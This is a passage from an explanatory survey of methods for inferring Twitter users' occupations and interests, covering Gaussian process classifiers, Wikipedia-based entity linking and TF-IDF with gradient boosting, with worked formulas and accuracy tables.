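If they differ by one unit on Health instead, with an average lengthscale of 2.76, the similarity is about 0.94. Arts therefore separates users more than Health does. At two units apart, the similarity is 0.33 for Arts and 0.77 for Health. If the users differ by one unit on both topics, the two effects multiply, and the similarity is about 0.71. (These lengthscales are averages over nine classifiers, so no single classifier would give exactly these values. The topic scores are standardised, which normally means that one unit is one standard deviation.)

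A topic with an extremely long lengthscale effectively drops out of the model, because it makes no difference to the similarity. Giving each feature its own lengthscale and learning them all from the data is called automatic relevance determination (ARD). *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) demonstrates ARD on 120 artificial data points with two inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The relevant input got a lengthscale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140.

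The program chooses the lengthscales that make the training labels most probable, after averaging over all the functions that the model allows. If the outcome is a continuous number, the quantity to maximise is

$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{\top} K_y^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2} \log |K_y| - \tfrac{N}{2} \log 2\pi$$

where $y$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ training cases and $K_y$ holds their similarities to one another, plus an allowance for noise. The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises flexibility, because a model that could fit almost any set of labels has to spread its probability thinly over all of them. This built-in penalty is why the team didn't need the 10% of users they had set aside for validation.

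To predict a new case $x_*$, the model calculates

$$\bar{f}(x_*) = k_*^{\top} K_y^{-1} y$$

where $k_*$ lists the new case's similarity to every training case. The result is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, in which similar cases count for more. The matrix $K_y^{-1}$ corrects for overlap, so that ten nearly identical training users don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Because jobs are categories, the team trained nine classifiers, one for each major group, to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is this user a professional?" A logistic function turns each classifier's score into a probability, and the program picks the group with the highest one. The exact formulas don't apply to yes-or-no labels, so the team used an approximation called expectation propagation. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of training users, so they reduced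 it by summarising the roughly 4,150 training users with 500 reference points.

### Which features and classifiers worked

The two other classifiers were logistic regression and a support vector machine. Logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, so more talk about a topic always pushes the prediction in the same direction. The support vector machine used the same form of kernel as the Gaussian process, but with one lengthscale for all features. Accuracy over the nine major groups was as follows.

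| Features | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "professional") | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 18 account statistics | 34.0% | 31.5% | 34.2% |
| SVD embeddings, 200 numbers | 40.0% | 43.1% | 43.8% |
| NPMI clusters, 200 | 44.2% | 47.9% | 48.2% |
| word2vec embeddings, 50 numbers | 42.5% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| word2vec clusters, 30 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 47.1% |
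| word2vec clusters, 50 | 42.3% | 48.5% | 47.9% |
| word2vec clusters, 100 | 44.4% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| word2vec clusters, 200 | 46.9% | 51.7% | 52.7% |

No classifier using account statistics, such as follower counts and tweets per day, beat the majority baseline. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues conclude that popularity and general behaviour on Twitter are spread fairly evenly across occupational classes. Combining several sets of features brought only small gains.

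Accuracy rose with the number of word2vec clusters, from 47.1% with 30 to 52.7% with 200. The team didn't test more than 200, so a larger number might have raised accuracy further.

Clusters mostly beat embeddings, probably because the team represented each user by adding up the embeddings of every word the user had written. If a nurse writes "the" 400 times and "ward" 12 times, "the" contributes 33 times as often to the total. Everybody writes "the" a lot, so users' totals look rather similar, and the few words that set the nurse apart make little difference. Positive and negative values can also cancel out in the sum. With clusters, "ward" adds to the count for one topic and "the" adds to another, so common words can't obscure the ones that point to a job.

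The evidence that clusters work better than embeddings is good for the SVD features. With the Gaussian process, embeddings were ahead at size 30, but clusters led by 1.9 percentage points at size 50, 3.7 at size 100 and 4.4 at size 200. The evidence is weaker for word2vec. At size 50, the only size available for both, the embeddings did slightly better than the clusters with all three classifiers. The best clusters had four times as many features as the word2vec embeddings, which could account for much of their lead.

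### Was the Gaussian process really better?

The Gaussian process beat the support vector machine by one percentage point, 52.7% to 51.7%. On a test set of about 519 people, that is a difference of about five people. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ users is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.527 \times 0.473}{519}} \approx 0.022$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points either way, which puts the Gaussian process's true accuracy anywhere between about 48% and 57%.

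That calculation is a little too pessimistic for comparing two models on the same people, where only the users whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Even so, the Gaussian process's five-person lead is not significant at the 5% level. The evidence for it would be strongest if the Gaussian process got everyone right whom the support vector machine did, plus five more. A two-sided sign test would then give $p \approx 0.06$, the same as for five heads in five coin tosses.

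The Gaussian process classified about 30 more of the 519 people correctly than logistic regression did, a gap of 5.8 points. Sampling error could explain a gap that large only if exactly one of the two models was right for more than 230 people, which is unlikely because both were trained on the same features. The Gaussian process's ability to fit curved relationships therefore probably helped.

It is unclear how many users were in the test. The paper describes a single test set of 10% of the users, but the slides by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues label the same accuracy figures "Stratified 10 fold cross-validation", which tests every user once. If the slides are right, the one-point lead represents about 52 people out of 5,191 and could be real.

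When Aletras and Chamberlain later retrained the classifiers on the users still available, the support vector machine scored 49.47%, almost level with the Gaussian process at 49.64%. Logistic regression scored 46.57%, which narrowed its gap to about three points. The choice of features mattered more than the choice between the two stronger classifiers. In the original study, replacing the 200 NPMI clusters with 200 word2vec clusters raised the Gaussian process's accuracy by 4.5 points. The method doesn't do as well on every data set, though. A version that Davoudi and colleagues rebuilt in 2026 scored only 22.08% on 18 American occupational groups.

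Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues also tried finer classifications of their own users.

| Level | Classes | Majority baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major groups | 9 | 34.4% | 52.7% |
| Sub-major groups | 22 | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| Minor groups | 55 | 3.4% | 29.2% |

Moving from 22 classes to 55 lowered the score by less than five points, a surprisingly small drop. One reason may be that a minor group such as therapy professionals has its own vocabulary, which the broad groups lack.

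### Mistakes between neighbouring classes

Most of the model's mistakes put people in a class near their own. It often labelled administrative workers (group 4) as professionals (group 2) or associate professionals (group 3). Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues point out that these groups contain related jobs, such as accountants and assistant accountants. Their other example, doctors and nurses, doesn't fit, because the 2010 classification puts both in group 2. They conclude that the model picks up a user's general level of skill.

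Class sizes offer a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. Groups 2 and 3 make up 55% of the users, and a classifier with little evidence about a user is most often right when it predicts a large class. It would therefore put many managers and administrators in group 2 or 3 even if it had learned nothing about skill. Aletras and Chamberlain found the same kind of error in their models, which misclassified users in groups 1, 3 and 4 as professionals.

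Better evidence for a skill gradient comes from comparing the topics themselves, which doesn't involve the classifier's guesses. The team measured how much each pair of classes differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q_i)$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of topic $i$ in the two classes' tweets. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. It was larger for classes further apart in the numbering, and two blocks of similar classes stood out, groups 1 and 2 at the top and groups 6 to 9 at the bottom. But all the differences were small. The scale on the team's chart ends at 0.03, while two classes with no topics in common would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. People in very different jobs mostly tweet about the same things, which helps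 explain why the best model was still wrong nearly half the time.

### Which topics gave people away

The team ranked the 200 topics in each of the nine classifiers by lengthscale, from shortest to longest. They then calculated each topic's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by its rank, averaged over the nine classifiers. Arts scored 0.43, well ahead of Health at 0.20, Beauty Care at 0.19, Higher Education at 0.18 and Software Engineering at 0.17.

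The measure favours topics that rank near the top for a few classes, even if they matter little for the rest. Beauty Care came third despite having the longest average lengthscale of the ten topics listed. It was probably decisive for one or two classes, and group 6, which includes hairdressers, is an obvious candidate.

A short lengthscale is also an imperfect sign that a feature is useful. In *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) generated artificial data in which eight inputs contributed equally to the outcome, some in almost a straight line and others along a curve. Across 200 data sets with evenly spread inputs, the lengthscales made about half of the inputs, those with straighter relationships to the outcome, look nearly irrelevant. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) also calls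 the lengthscale "an unreliable indicator of predictive relevance". Arts may therefore rank first partly because its relationship with occupation is strongly curved. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues read the ranking as showing which topic would predict best if used alone, but it can't show that because the model learned all 200 lengthscales together.

Simple averages avoid these problems. The team compared how often users in the top block (managers and professionals) and the bottom block (caring, sales, machine and elementary jobs) used words from ten of the highest-ranked topics. The figures are per thousand words.

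| Topic | Some of its most frequent words | Groups 1–2 | Groups 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering | service, data, system | 6.31 | 2.54 |
| Higher Education | students, research, board | 6.04 | 2.56 |
| Corporate | patent, industry, reports | 5.15 | 1.41 |
| Arts | art, design, print | 4.95 | 2.79 |
| Health | risk, cancer, mental | 4.45 | 2.13 |
| Cooking | recipe, meat, salad | 2.81 | 2.49 |
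| Politics | human, culture, justice | 2.14 | 1.06 |
| Elongated Words | wait, till, yay | 1.90 | 3.78 |
| Beauty Care | beauty, natural, dry | 1.40 | 2.24 |
| Football | van, foster, cole | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The largest relative difference is in the Corporate cluster, whose words managers and professionals used nearly four times as often as the lower block did (about 52 against 14 in every 10,000 words). Words in the Elongated Words cluster, such as "yaaayy" and "woooo", were twice as common in the lower block. That label is a bit misleading, because the cluster's most frequent words include ordinary ones like "wait" and "till".

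Every difference was statistically significant ($p < 10^{-5}$), even the one for Football, where the averages are almost equal. The team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions rather than just averages. With roughly 2,300 users in one block and 760 in the other, the test can detect differences too small to help much with prediction.

The team expected executives to write more about business, and they do seem to. It also expected people in manufacturing to write more about their personal interests, but the lower block, which includes factory workers, wrote no more about football or cooking than managers and professionals did. The team thought sales workers would be chattier than everyone else, but the data set has too few of them to judge this with much confidence.

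### Job talk or social class?

Some of the language the model learned from is plainly about work. Software developers write about data and systems, and nurses write about patients. The high accuracy on 55 minor groups, relative to the baseline, also suggests this, because knowing a person's general level of education would not distinguish a therapist from an engineer. The Arts cluster distinguishes group 5, the skilled trades, from all the others. The team attribute this to artists, but the British classification puts artists in group 3. Printers and other craft workers, who belong to group 5, are a more likely source of words such as "print", "canvas" and "lettering".

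Other topics seem to reflect education and social class. Talk about politics rose steadily with skill level across all nine classes, though probably few of these people work in politics. The cluster covers religion, culture and ideology, and includes words such as "colonialism" and "marxism" that people often pick up at university. Writing "yaaayy" may partly reflect age rather than the work itself, since younger people are more likely to be in junior or low-paid jobs, and the team did not control for age.

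Many topics could reflect either a user's job or something else about them. A user who scores high on Higher Education may be a lecturer, an office worker with a degree, or a bartender who is still a student. The topic can help the classifier choose a class without distinguishing these cases. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues do not report retraining the classifier without the work-related clusters, so it is unclear how much of its 52.7% accuracy comes from people talking about their jobs.

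## What do the names in tweets reveal once they are linked to a knowledge base?

The 2015 study's word clusters group footballers' names together but hold no information about who the players are. A footballer's Wikipedia entry, however, lists the player's clubs and belongs to categories that lead up to English football and to sport in general. A program that matches a name in a tweet to the right entry can use this information even when the tweet doesn't contain the word "football". Wikipedia's editors also keep adding new players, while the clusters go out of date.

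Entity linking matches names in text to entries in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, Wikidata or DBpedia, a database version of Wikipedia. An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or thing. *TweetNERD* (Mishra, Saini and colleagues, 2022) describes the task in two steps. A program first finds the mentions, the phrases that name an entity. For each mention $m$, it then chooses one entry from a set of candidates $C(m)$, or the label NIL if none can be assigned.

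*Discovering Users' Topics of Interest on Twitter* (Michelson and Macskassy, 2010) uses entity linking to profile Twitter users. Its system, Twopics, takes a user's tweets and returns a ranked list of Wikipedia categories.

### From a tweet to a list of topics

Michelson and Macskassy, who built the Twopics system, give the example of a football tweet that mentions Arsenal, Walcott and Becks. Arsenal is a London club, Theo Walcott played for it, and Becks is David Beckham's nickname. A football fan would recognize these names at once, but Twopics needs several steps to identify them.

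The method starts by treating capitalised words as possible names. This is simple and needs no training data, but it misses Arsenal, the football club, when a user types the name in lowercase.

Next, Twopics looks up each name in Wikipedia. "Arsenal" has about 50 possible entries, including ones for the London club, clubs in Argentina and Russia, and a store of weapons. Twopics compares the words of the tweet with the words of each entry and picks the entry with the most overlap. "Walcott" helps because it is likely to appear in the London club's entry and unlikely to appear in one about weapons. Tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, so the choice could depend on two or three words.

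Twopics then collects the categories of the chosen entry, the parents of those categories, and so on for five levels. For the London club, these might include football clubs in London, then football clubs in England, then English sport. Twopics does this for every name in the user's tweets and counts how often each category appears at each level.

Counts alone would favour very broad categories, because paths from almost any entry eventually meet in them. A category such as "Culture" could come first for everybody. Twopics therefore multiplies each count by $1/b^d$, where $d$ is the level and $b$ is a constant, 20.96. If $f_d(c)$ is the number of times category $c$ turns up at level $d$, its score is

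$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{d} \frac{f_d(c)}{b^d}$$

A category that turns up 4 times at level 2 and 8 times at level 3 scores

$$\frac{4}{20.96^2} + \frac{8}{20.96^3} \approx 0.0091 + 0.0009 = 0.0100$$

The four lower appearances contribute about ten times as much as the eight higher ones. One appearance at any level counts as much as about 21 at the next level up and 439 at the level above that. This discount would be natural if each category had about 21 subcategories, because each step up would then make a topic about 21 times less specific. In practice, the discount makes specific categories nearly always outrank broad ones.

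### Good profiles from bad links

Michelson and Macskassy tested the profiles of four Twitter accounts. Of the top five categories for each account, 95% (19 of 20) were relevant to the user. Of the top 25, 85% (85 of 100) were relevant. So about 66 of the 80 categories ranked 6 to 25 were relevant, a somewhat lower share than in the top five.

The links were much less accurate. Twopics linked 191 of 365 entities (52.3%) to the right entry. Picking a candidate at random would have been right 5.2% of the time, so word overlap helped a great deal.

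The profiles can still be useful despite these errors because correct links tend to share categories, while wrong links are usually scattered across unrelated ones. Suppose a football fan's tweets contain 100 names, 60 of them from English football, and half of all links are correct. About 30 links then correctly lead to English football. The 50 wrong ones might lead to a village in Norfolk, a battleship or a jazz album, and few of those categories turn up more than once or twice. Some wrong links even help, such as when Twopics confuses one English footballer with another, because the two players probably share several categories.

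The method only works when the errors are scattered. If a user often mentions one name and the program makes the same mistake each time, the wrong category builds up just as a correct one would. The method also needs a fair number of names, so it should do worse on people who rarely mention any.

Four accounts are too few to show how well Twopics works on Twitter users in general. The 100 categories are also not independent tests, because each user's categories come from the same names and many overlap. The measure also ignores omissions. A profile listing 25 football categories for the hypothetical nurse would score 100%, even though it left out the dog and the hospital.

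### A football reporter and a football fan

Twopics identifies Twitter users' interests. Michelson and Macskassy never tested it on occupation, and its output doesn't include jobs. A category such as "Football in England" describes what a user writes about, and many people write about things they don't do for a living.

A football reporter and a football fan might both mention Arsenal, Walcott and Becks every week, and Twopics would give them the same profile, even though the fan could have any job. The rest of their text distinguishes them, since the reporter may write "my interview with Walcott" and the fan "watching Walcott with my dad". But Twopics uses those words only to decide which entry a name refers to, then discards them. More tweets wouldn't help, because they would only make both profiles more clearly about football.

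Guessing the most likely job for each kind of profile would not find football reporters, because football has far more fans than reporters. If 1,000 accounts have a football profile and five of them belong to reporters, labelling all 1,000 as reporters would be wrong 995 times. Labelling none of them as reporters would be wrong only five times, but it would miss every reporter. The 2015 study also suggests that football words reveal little about a person's job, since its users in high-skilled and low-skilled jobs used them almost equally often.

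Relying on names could make the prediction worse for the nurse. A word-cluster classifier would count "ward", "night shift" and "patient", which are strong clues. Twopics uses these words only as context because they aren't names. It would pick up the names of the football club and its players instead, and return a list of football categories.

Colleagues' names wouldn't help much, because most people have no Wikipedia entry. Trained annotators linked names in Mishra et al.'s collection of 340,000 tweets to Wikidata, with three people reading each tweet. They left about 104,000 of the 356,000 mentions (29%) unlinked. For roughly 60,000 of these they found no suitable entry, and for 45,000 the tweet was too unclear to choose between candidates, as in "Anil is playing". The unlinked share may be lower in everyday tweets, because the team deliberately included many names that are hard to tell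 apart. But so many tweets in the first batches had no names that the team began selecting tweets likely to have one.

In *Towards Twitter User Recommendation Based on User Relations and Taxonomical Analysis*, Slabbekoorn, Noro and Tokuda (2013) wanted to recommend accounts that regularly post about a topic. They rejected using names alone because they found names too sparse and some topics impossible to recognise from them.

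Names probably work better for some jobs than for others. Software developers mention products such as Linux and GitHub, and academics mention universities and conferences, all of which are likely to have entries in the knowledge base. Researchers could also train a classifier on the category counts of users with known jobs, to learn which interests go with which jobs. The 2015 study used its word clusters in roughly this way. Twopics doesn't learn from labelled users.

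Inferring an occupation with this method therefore requires adding the last step, as Davoudi and colleagues did when they used it as a baseline for language models. Their version maps names to DBpedia categories and infers an attribute from how often each category occurs, which gave 27.42% accuracy on 18 occupational groups. They describe it as capturing "topical interests rather than textual semantics". A low score on jobs is therefore weak evidence of how well Twopics did what Michelson and Macskassy designed it to do.

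### Fixed lists of interests

Most of the work that followed also predicted interests. In *Inferring User Interests in Microblogging Social Networks*, Piao and Breslin (2017) reviewed more than 50 studies and placed Twopics in a large group that aimed to predict user interests. Most of the others recommended things such as news articles, web links or research papers. This shows what researchers wanted these profiles for, although one would expect such uses in a survey of interests. A system can recommend a football match report without knowing whether the reader watches football for work.

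A raw list of Wikipedia categories is awkward to use because two people with the same interest can end up with different categories. The categories also don't form a neat tree. Slabbekoorn and colleagues counted nearly a million, most with more than one parent. They instead used YAGO, a hierarchy of over 100,000 classes in which nearly every class has a single parent.

Other researchers kept Wikipedia's categories but fixed the list of possible answers. Jipmo and colleagues introduced a system called Frisk in 2017 that ranks a few broad interests, such as politics and sports, by their distance from the words in a user's tweets. It links ordinary words as well as names, so "goalkeeper" counts even if no player is mentioned. Each interest corresponds to all the categories with its name in their titles. The relevance of an article $a$ to an interest $i$ is

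$$r(a, i) = \frac{1}{\min_{c} \text{dist}(a, c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the categories for that interest and the distance is the number of links between the two. The article "Goalkeeper" belongs directly to "Sports terminology", so its distance from sports is 1 and it adds 1 to the user's sports score. An article two steps away adds a half. Frisk searches only three levels up, because the connections soon become strange. At one time "Firearm laws" was three levels below "Sports", by way of "Politics and sports" and "Gun politics".

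One of Frisk's two versions works in any language and always gives a word its most common or most popular meaning, so it links "Java" to the Indonesian island even in tweets about the programming language. Because this error repeats, it doesn't cancel out. It would affect programmers in particular, although their other words may make up for it.

The other version uses a program called TagMe, in which the words of a text vote on each other's meanings. If word $v$ has a set of possible meanings $A_v$, its vote for meaning $a$ of another word is

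$$\text{vote}_v(a) = \frac{1}{|A_v|} \sum_{b \in A_v} \text{rel}(b, a) \, P(b \mid v)$$

Here $\text{rel}(b, a)$ measures how closely two Wikipedia articles are related, and $P(b \mid v)$ is how often $v$ refers to $b$. Suppose "Walcott" means the footballer 80% of the time and a village 20% of the time. If the footballer's relatedness to Arsenal the club is 0.9 and the village's is 0.1, the vote for the club is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.37. If the footballer and the village each have a relatedness of 0.1 to a weapons store, the vote for that meaning is 0.05. TagMe can therefore use the connection between two names even when the tweet has few other words.

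The any-language version of Frisk achieved a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.80 with only 50 tweets per user, in a test on 1,347 users who wrote in English, French, Italian or Spanish. Each user had one of five main interests, and most errors were between related interests. Of the 322 users it labelled as interested in politics, 77 had another main interest, which for 59 of them was the economy.

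On the mixed-language data, ordinary classifiers trained on word weights had F1 scores below 0.6, while Frisk came close to 0.9. But when all the users wrote in English, two of the three classifiers beat Frisk on all five interests. The knowledge base's main advantages were that it worked across languages and needed no labelled users. The test was fairly easy, because the developers had found the users by searching Twitter for words such as "politics" and "football" and removed by hand anyone who didn't fit.

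Torrero, Caprini and Miorandi (2018), in *A Wikipedia-based approach to profiling activities on social media*, used 18 fixed interests. They counted the upward paths from a topic to each interest as well as measuring the shortest one. If $n(T, S)$ paths lead from topic $T$ to interest $S$ and the shortest has length $l(T, S)$, the weight is

$$w(T, S) \propto n(T, S) \, e^{-\alpha \left(l(T, S) - l_{\min}(T)\right)}$$

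where $l_{\min}(T)$ is the shortest path from the topic to any interest, and $\alpha$ is 3 in their examples. In the Italian Wikipedia, "Recession" has two paths to economics, the shorter of length 4, and one path to politics of length 5. Economics gets about 98% of the weight and politics 2%.

The result depends on how far the program searches. With a limit of six steps, the Norse god Thor is 88.2% religion and 11.8% politics, the latter because he is a god of war. With a limit of ten steps, politics rises to 30.2%, so Torrero and colleagues preferred the shorter limit.

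The difference between interests and jobs is clearest in a method that uses real occupations to infer interests. Lim and Datta (2013), in *Interest Classification of Twitter Users using Wikipedia*, looked at the celebrities a user follows and read the "occupation" field in each celebrity's Wikipedia entry. A user who follows a basketball player is recorded as interested in sports. If three of a user's four celebrity-category matches are in music, the user's interest in music is 0.75. These occupations belong to the celebrities and don't show what the follower does for a living.

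Lim and Datta used a program to assign celebrities to categories. In a test on 1,000 popular accounts, it found at least one of 15 categories for 83.9% of them. This approach can profile people who never tweet, but it uses only a small share of the accounts they follow. Piao and Breslin cite two studies in which only 10% and 12.7% of the accounts that users followed could be matched to Wikipedia entries.

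### Asking for the occupation directly

Unlike these systems, the method in *Towards Open-Domain Twitter User Profile Inference* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) predicts jobs. The researchers linked whole accounts, rather than the names in tweets, to the owners' Wikidata entries, and used those entries as the correct answers for training and testing. Their data covers about 152,000 public figures, with up to 100 recent tweets each, and 58 attributes such as birthplace, employer and sports team. Occupation was the most common attribute.

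Two kinds of model have been compared for inferring a user's attributes, such as occupation, from their text. An extraction model marks the words that state the answer, so it can find "politician" only if the word is there. A generation model, built on the small language model T5, receives the name of an attribute and a section of the user's text and writes an answer, so it can produce "tennis player" for someone who only mentions a match and a daughter's first tennis lesson. It repeats this for each section and keeps the most frequent answer, or gives none if its confidence is too low.

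An answer counted as correct only if it was identical to Wikidata's. These are the F1 scores, on a 0 to 100 scale, for all test answers and for the 13.56% that appeared word for word in the user's tweets or profile.

| Method | All answers | Answers that appear in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Random value | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Most common value | 14.19 | 4.77 |
| Extraction | 12.79 | 71.80 |
| Generation | 49.92 | 72.84 |

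The extraction and generation models were almost equally good when the answer was in the text. Over all answers, the extraction model did worse than always giving the most common value, because most answers weren't in the text. The generation model got 43.4% of all answers right and 68.6% of those in the text, which implies that it got about 39% of the rest right. Nearly four fifths of its correct answers were not in the text, so a method that only looks for stated facts would miss most of what can be inferred from a user's text.

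The score of 49.92 covers all 58 attributes, not just occupation. On an older data set, Wen and colleagues' model reached an F1 of 71.76 for jobs, compared with 67.66 for an earlier system. That data set was designed for extraction, so the model's score mostly reflects how well it finds jobs that users had mentioned.

In the main test, the models could read each user's bio, username and display name as well as their tweets, whereas Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had deliberately withheld the bio. Without this profile information, the generation model's F1 fell from 50.23 to 46.10 on the data used for choosing settings, so most of its performance came from the tweets.

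Wikidata often lists several occupations for one person, and the researchers kept only the first, so a model that answered with the second would have been marked wrong. But the model also made real mistakes. It called one professional wrestler an actor, perhaps because the tweets contained the word "show". Wen and colleagues also point out that a doctor who never tweets about medicine is very hard to identify, and that studying public figures reveals little about jobs such as farm work.

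Names cause another problem when the user is a public figure, because they can reveal who that person is. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the examples of singers who announce their own tours and politicians who share news about themselves. A language model could identify such people from the names that recur in their tweets and recall their occupation instead of inferring it from what they write. The study anonymised the tweets before testing its system. Wen and colleagues left the account names in, so some of their model's correct answers could have come from recognising a famous person.

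## How do TF-IDF and gradient boosting predict personal traits?

TF-IDF gives every word a weight for each user, so the hypothetical nurse's "ward" and "patients" count as evidence, whereas entity linking uses such words only to work out what a name means. Gradient boosting can then turn those weights into a prediction. Davoudi and colleagues paired the two in the most accurate of the three classical methods they rebuilt. They credited the pairing to a 2011 study from Yahoo's research laboratory, but that study used gradient boosting without TF-IDF and didn't predict anyone's job.

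### Weighting words

TF-IDF is short for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". In one common version, the weight of word $w$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w, u) = \frac{n_{w,u}}{N_u} \times \ln \frac{U}{U_w}$$

Here $n_{w,u}$ is the number of times the user writes the word, $N_u$ is the total number of words the user writes, $U$ is the number of users in the data set, and $U_w$ is the number who use the word at least once. The fraction rises as the user writes the word more often, and the logarithm falls as more users write it.

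Suppose the nurse has written 6,000 words and the data set has 5,000 users. The nurse wrote "patients" 12 times, and only 50 users wrote it at all, so its weight is

$$\frac{12}{6000} \times \ln \frac{5000}{50} = 0.002 \times 4.605 \approx 0.0092$$

The nurse wrote "good" 60 times, but so did almost everyone else at some point (4,900 users), which gives

$$\frac{60}{6000} \times \ln \frac{5000}{4900} = 0.01 \times 0.0202 \approx 0.0002$$

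The nurse used "good" five times as often as "patients", but "patients" has about 46 times the weight. A word that every user writes gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Researchers often weight two-word and three-word phrases the same way, so "night shift" becomes its own feature.

The formula ignores people's jobs, so it gives rare words high weights whether or not they relate to work. If the nurse writes the dog's unusual name 100 times and nobody else uses it, the name gets a weight of about 0.14, 15 times that of "patients". Researchers therefore usually drop words that very few people use. TF-IDF also doesn't group related words as the 2015 clusters did, so a classifier has to use the labelled users to learn separately how "patients" and "ward" relate to occupation.

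### Gradient boosting on six users

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to a user's features, such as whether the weight of "patients" is above 0.005, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. One small tree makes crude predictions, so gradient boosting builds many in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

In a small example, three of six users work in health care (label 1) and three don't (label 0). Users A and B often write "patients". C writes "ward" but never "patients", and D, E and F write neither word.

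The program starts by predicting the average label, 0.5, for every user. It then calculates each user's residual, which is the label minus the current prediction. The residual is +0.5 for the three health workers and −0.5 for the others.

Next it picks the question that best separates high residuals from low ones, which is "does the user write 'patients'?" The residuals average 0.5 for the two users who write it and (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = −0.25 for the other four. These averages are the tree's predictions.

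The program adds only a fraction of this correction to its prediction. This fraction, called the shrinkage, is 0.5 here. The prediction for A and B rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and everyone else's falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. C now has the largest error, so the second tree splits on the word "ward".

| User | Label | First guess | Residual | After tree 1 | Residual | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
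| A, B | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.69 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.375 | +0.625 | 0.69 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.31 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the program gets C wrong after one tree and everyone right after two. The second tree also pulls A and B down a little, because they don't write "ward", and later trees would correct that. In general, if $h_m$ is the tree built in round $m$ and $\nu$ is the shrinkage, the prediction after that round is

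$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu \, h_m(x)$$

For yes-or-no labels, programs usually add the trees' outputs into a score and convert it to a probability with a logistic function. The residual is still the label minus the predicted probability. With 18 job groups, the program builds a separate series of trees for each group and picks the group with the highest score.

A low shrinkage limits the damage from any one tree that has fitted a chance pattern in the training data, but the program then needs more trees. With a shrinkage of 0.01, about 37% of the original error would remain after 100 trees and 0.7% after 500, even if each tree fitted the residuals perfectly.

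TF-IDF is a slightly odd match for decision trees, because a tree only checks whether a user's value for a word is above or below a threshold. The logarithm in the formula multiplies every user's value for a given word by the same number, which moves the threshold without changing which users fall on either side. The trees would therefore be the same if the program used each word's plain share of the user's text, unless it also rescales each user's list of weights to a standard length (as common software does) or uses the weights to decide which words to keep. The weighting matters more for support vector machines and logistic regression, which are sensitive to the scale of their features.

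### The 2011 study

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Twitter User Classification*, Pennacchiotti and Popescu (2011) set out to build one system that could learn any trait for which there were labelled users. They gave it features describing each user's profile, tweeting behaviour, social network and language.

They first checked whether profiles alone were enough to identify users' traits. Of 14 million users active in April 2010, 48% had a bio, but searching the bios for phrases such as "white woman" revealed the ethnicity of fewer than 0.1% of users. Editors also looked at the profile pictures of 15,000 random users. Fewer than half the pictures indicated a clear ethnicity, and 20% showed a celebrity or someone else instead of the account's owner. The final system therefore used mostly simple profile features, such as the length of the user name and the numbers of followers and accounts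 followed.

The behaviour features included the share of tweets that were replies and the share posted in each hour of the day. The network features recorded whom a user followed, replied to and retweeted.

For language, Pennacchiotti and Popescu looked for words typical of each class. If $|w, S_i|$ is the number of times that known members of class $c_i$ wrote word $w$, the word's score for that class is

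$$\text{proto}(w, c_i) = \frac{|w, S_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |w, S_j|}$$

A word that Democrats wrote 90 times and Republicans 10 times scores 0.9 for Democrats. The system kept the 200 highest-scoring words for each class and used each word's share of a user's text as a feature. Unlike TF-IDF, this score depends on the class labels, so it picks out words that separate the classes rather than words that are merely rare. But the score can mislead when a word occurs only a few times. The system dropped words that occurred five times or fewer, but a word that one Democrat wrote six times and no Republican wrote could still get a perfect score. The paper's typical Democratic words include "inequality", "homophobia" and, less obviously, "woody".

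The system also used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes each user as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. A word can belong to several LDA topics, but to only one of the 2015 word clusters. Pennacchiotti and Popescu trained a general 100-topic model on 4 million users, and another 100-topic model for each task on that task's training users. Other features measured whether a user wrote positively or negatively about particular famous people.

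They preferred topics and typical words to plain word counts because earlier studies had found that plain counts usually did worse. For classification, they used gradient boosting with 500 trees, a shrinkage of 0.01 and at most ten nodes per tree. They say any other learning algorithm could have been used instead.

### Democrats, ethnicity and Starbucks

Pennacchiotti and Popescu tested the system on three binary questions. The first was whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, using 10,338 people who had listed themselves under a party in two Twitter directories. The second was whether a user was African American, using 6,000 people who had stated their ethnicity in their profile. The third was whether a user followed Starbucks, using 5,000 followers and 5,000 non-followers.

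| Features | Party (accuracy) | Ethnicity (F1) | Starbucks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweeting behaviour | 0.605 | 0.514 | 0.597 |
| Profile | 0.684 | 0.609 | 0.735 |
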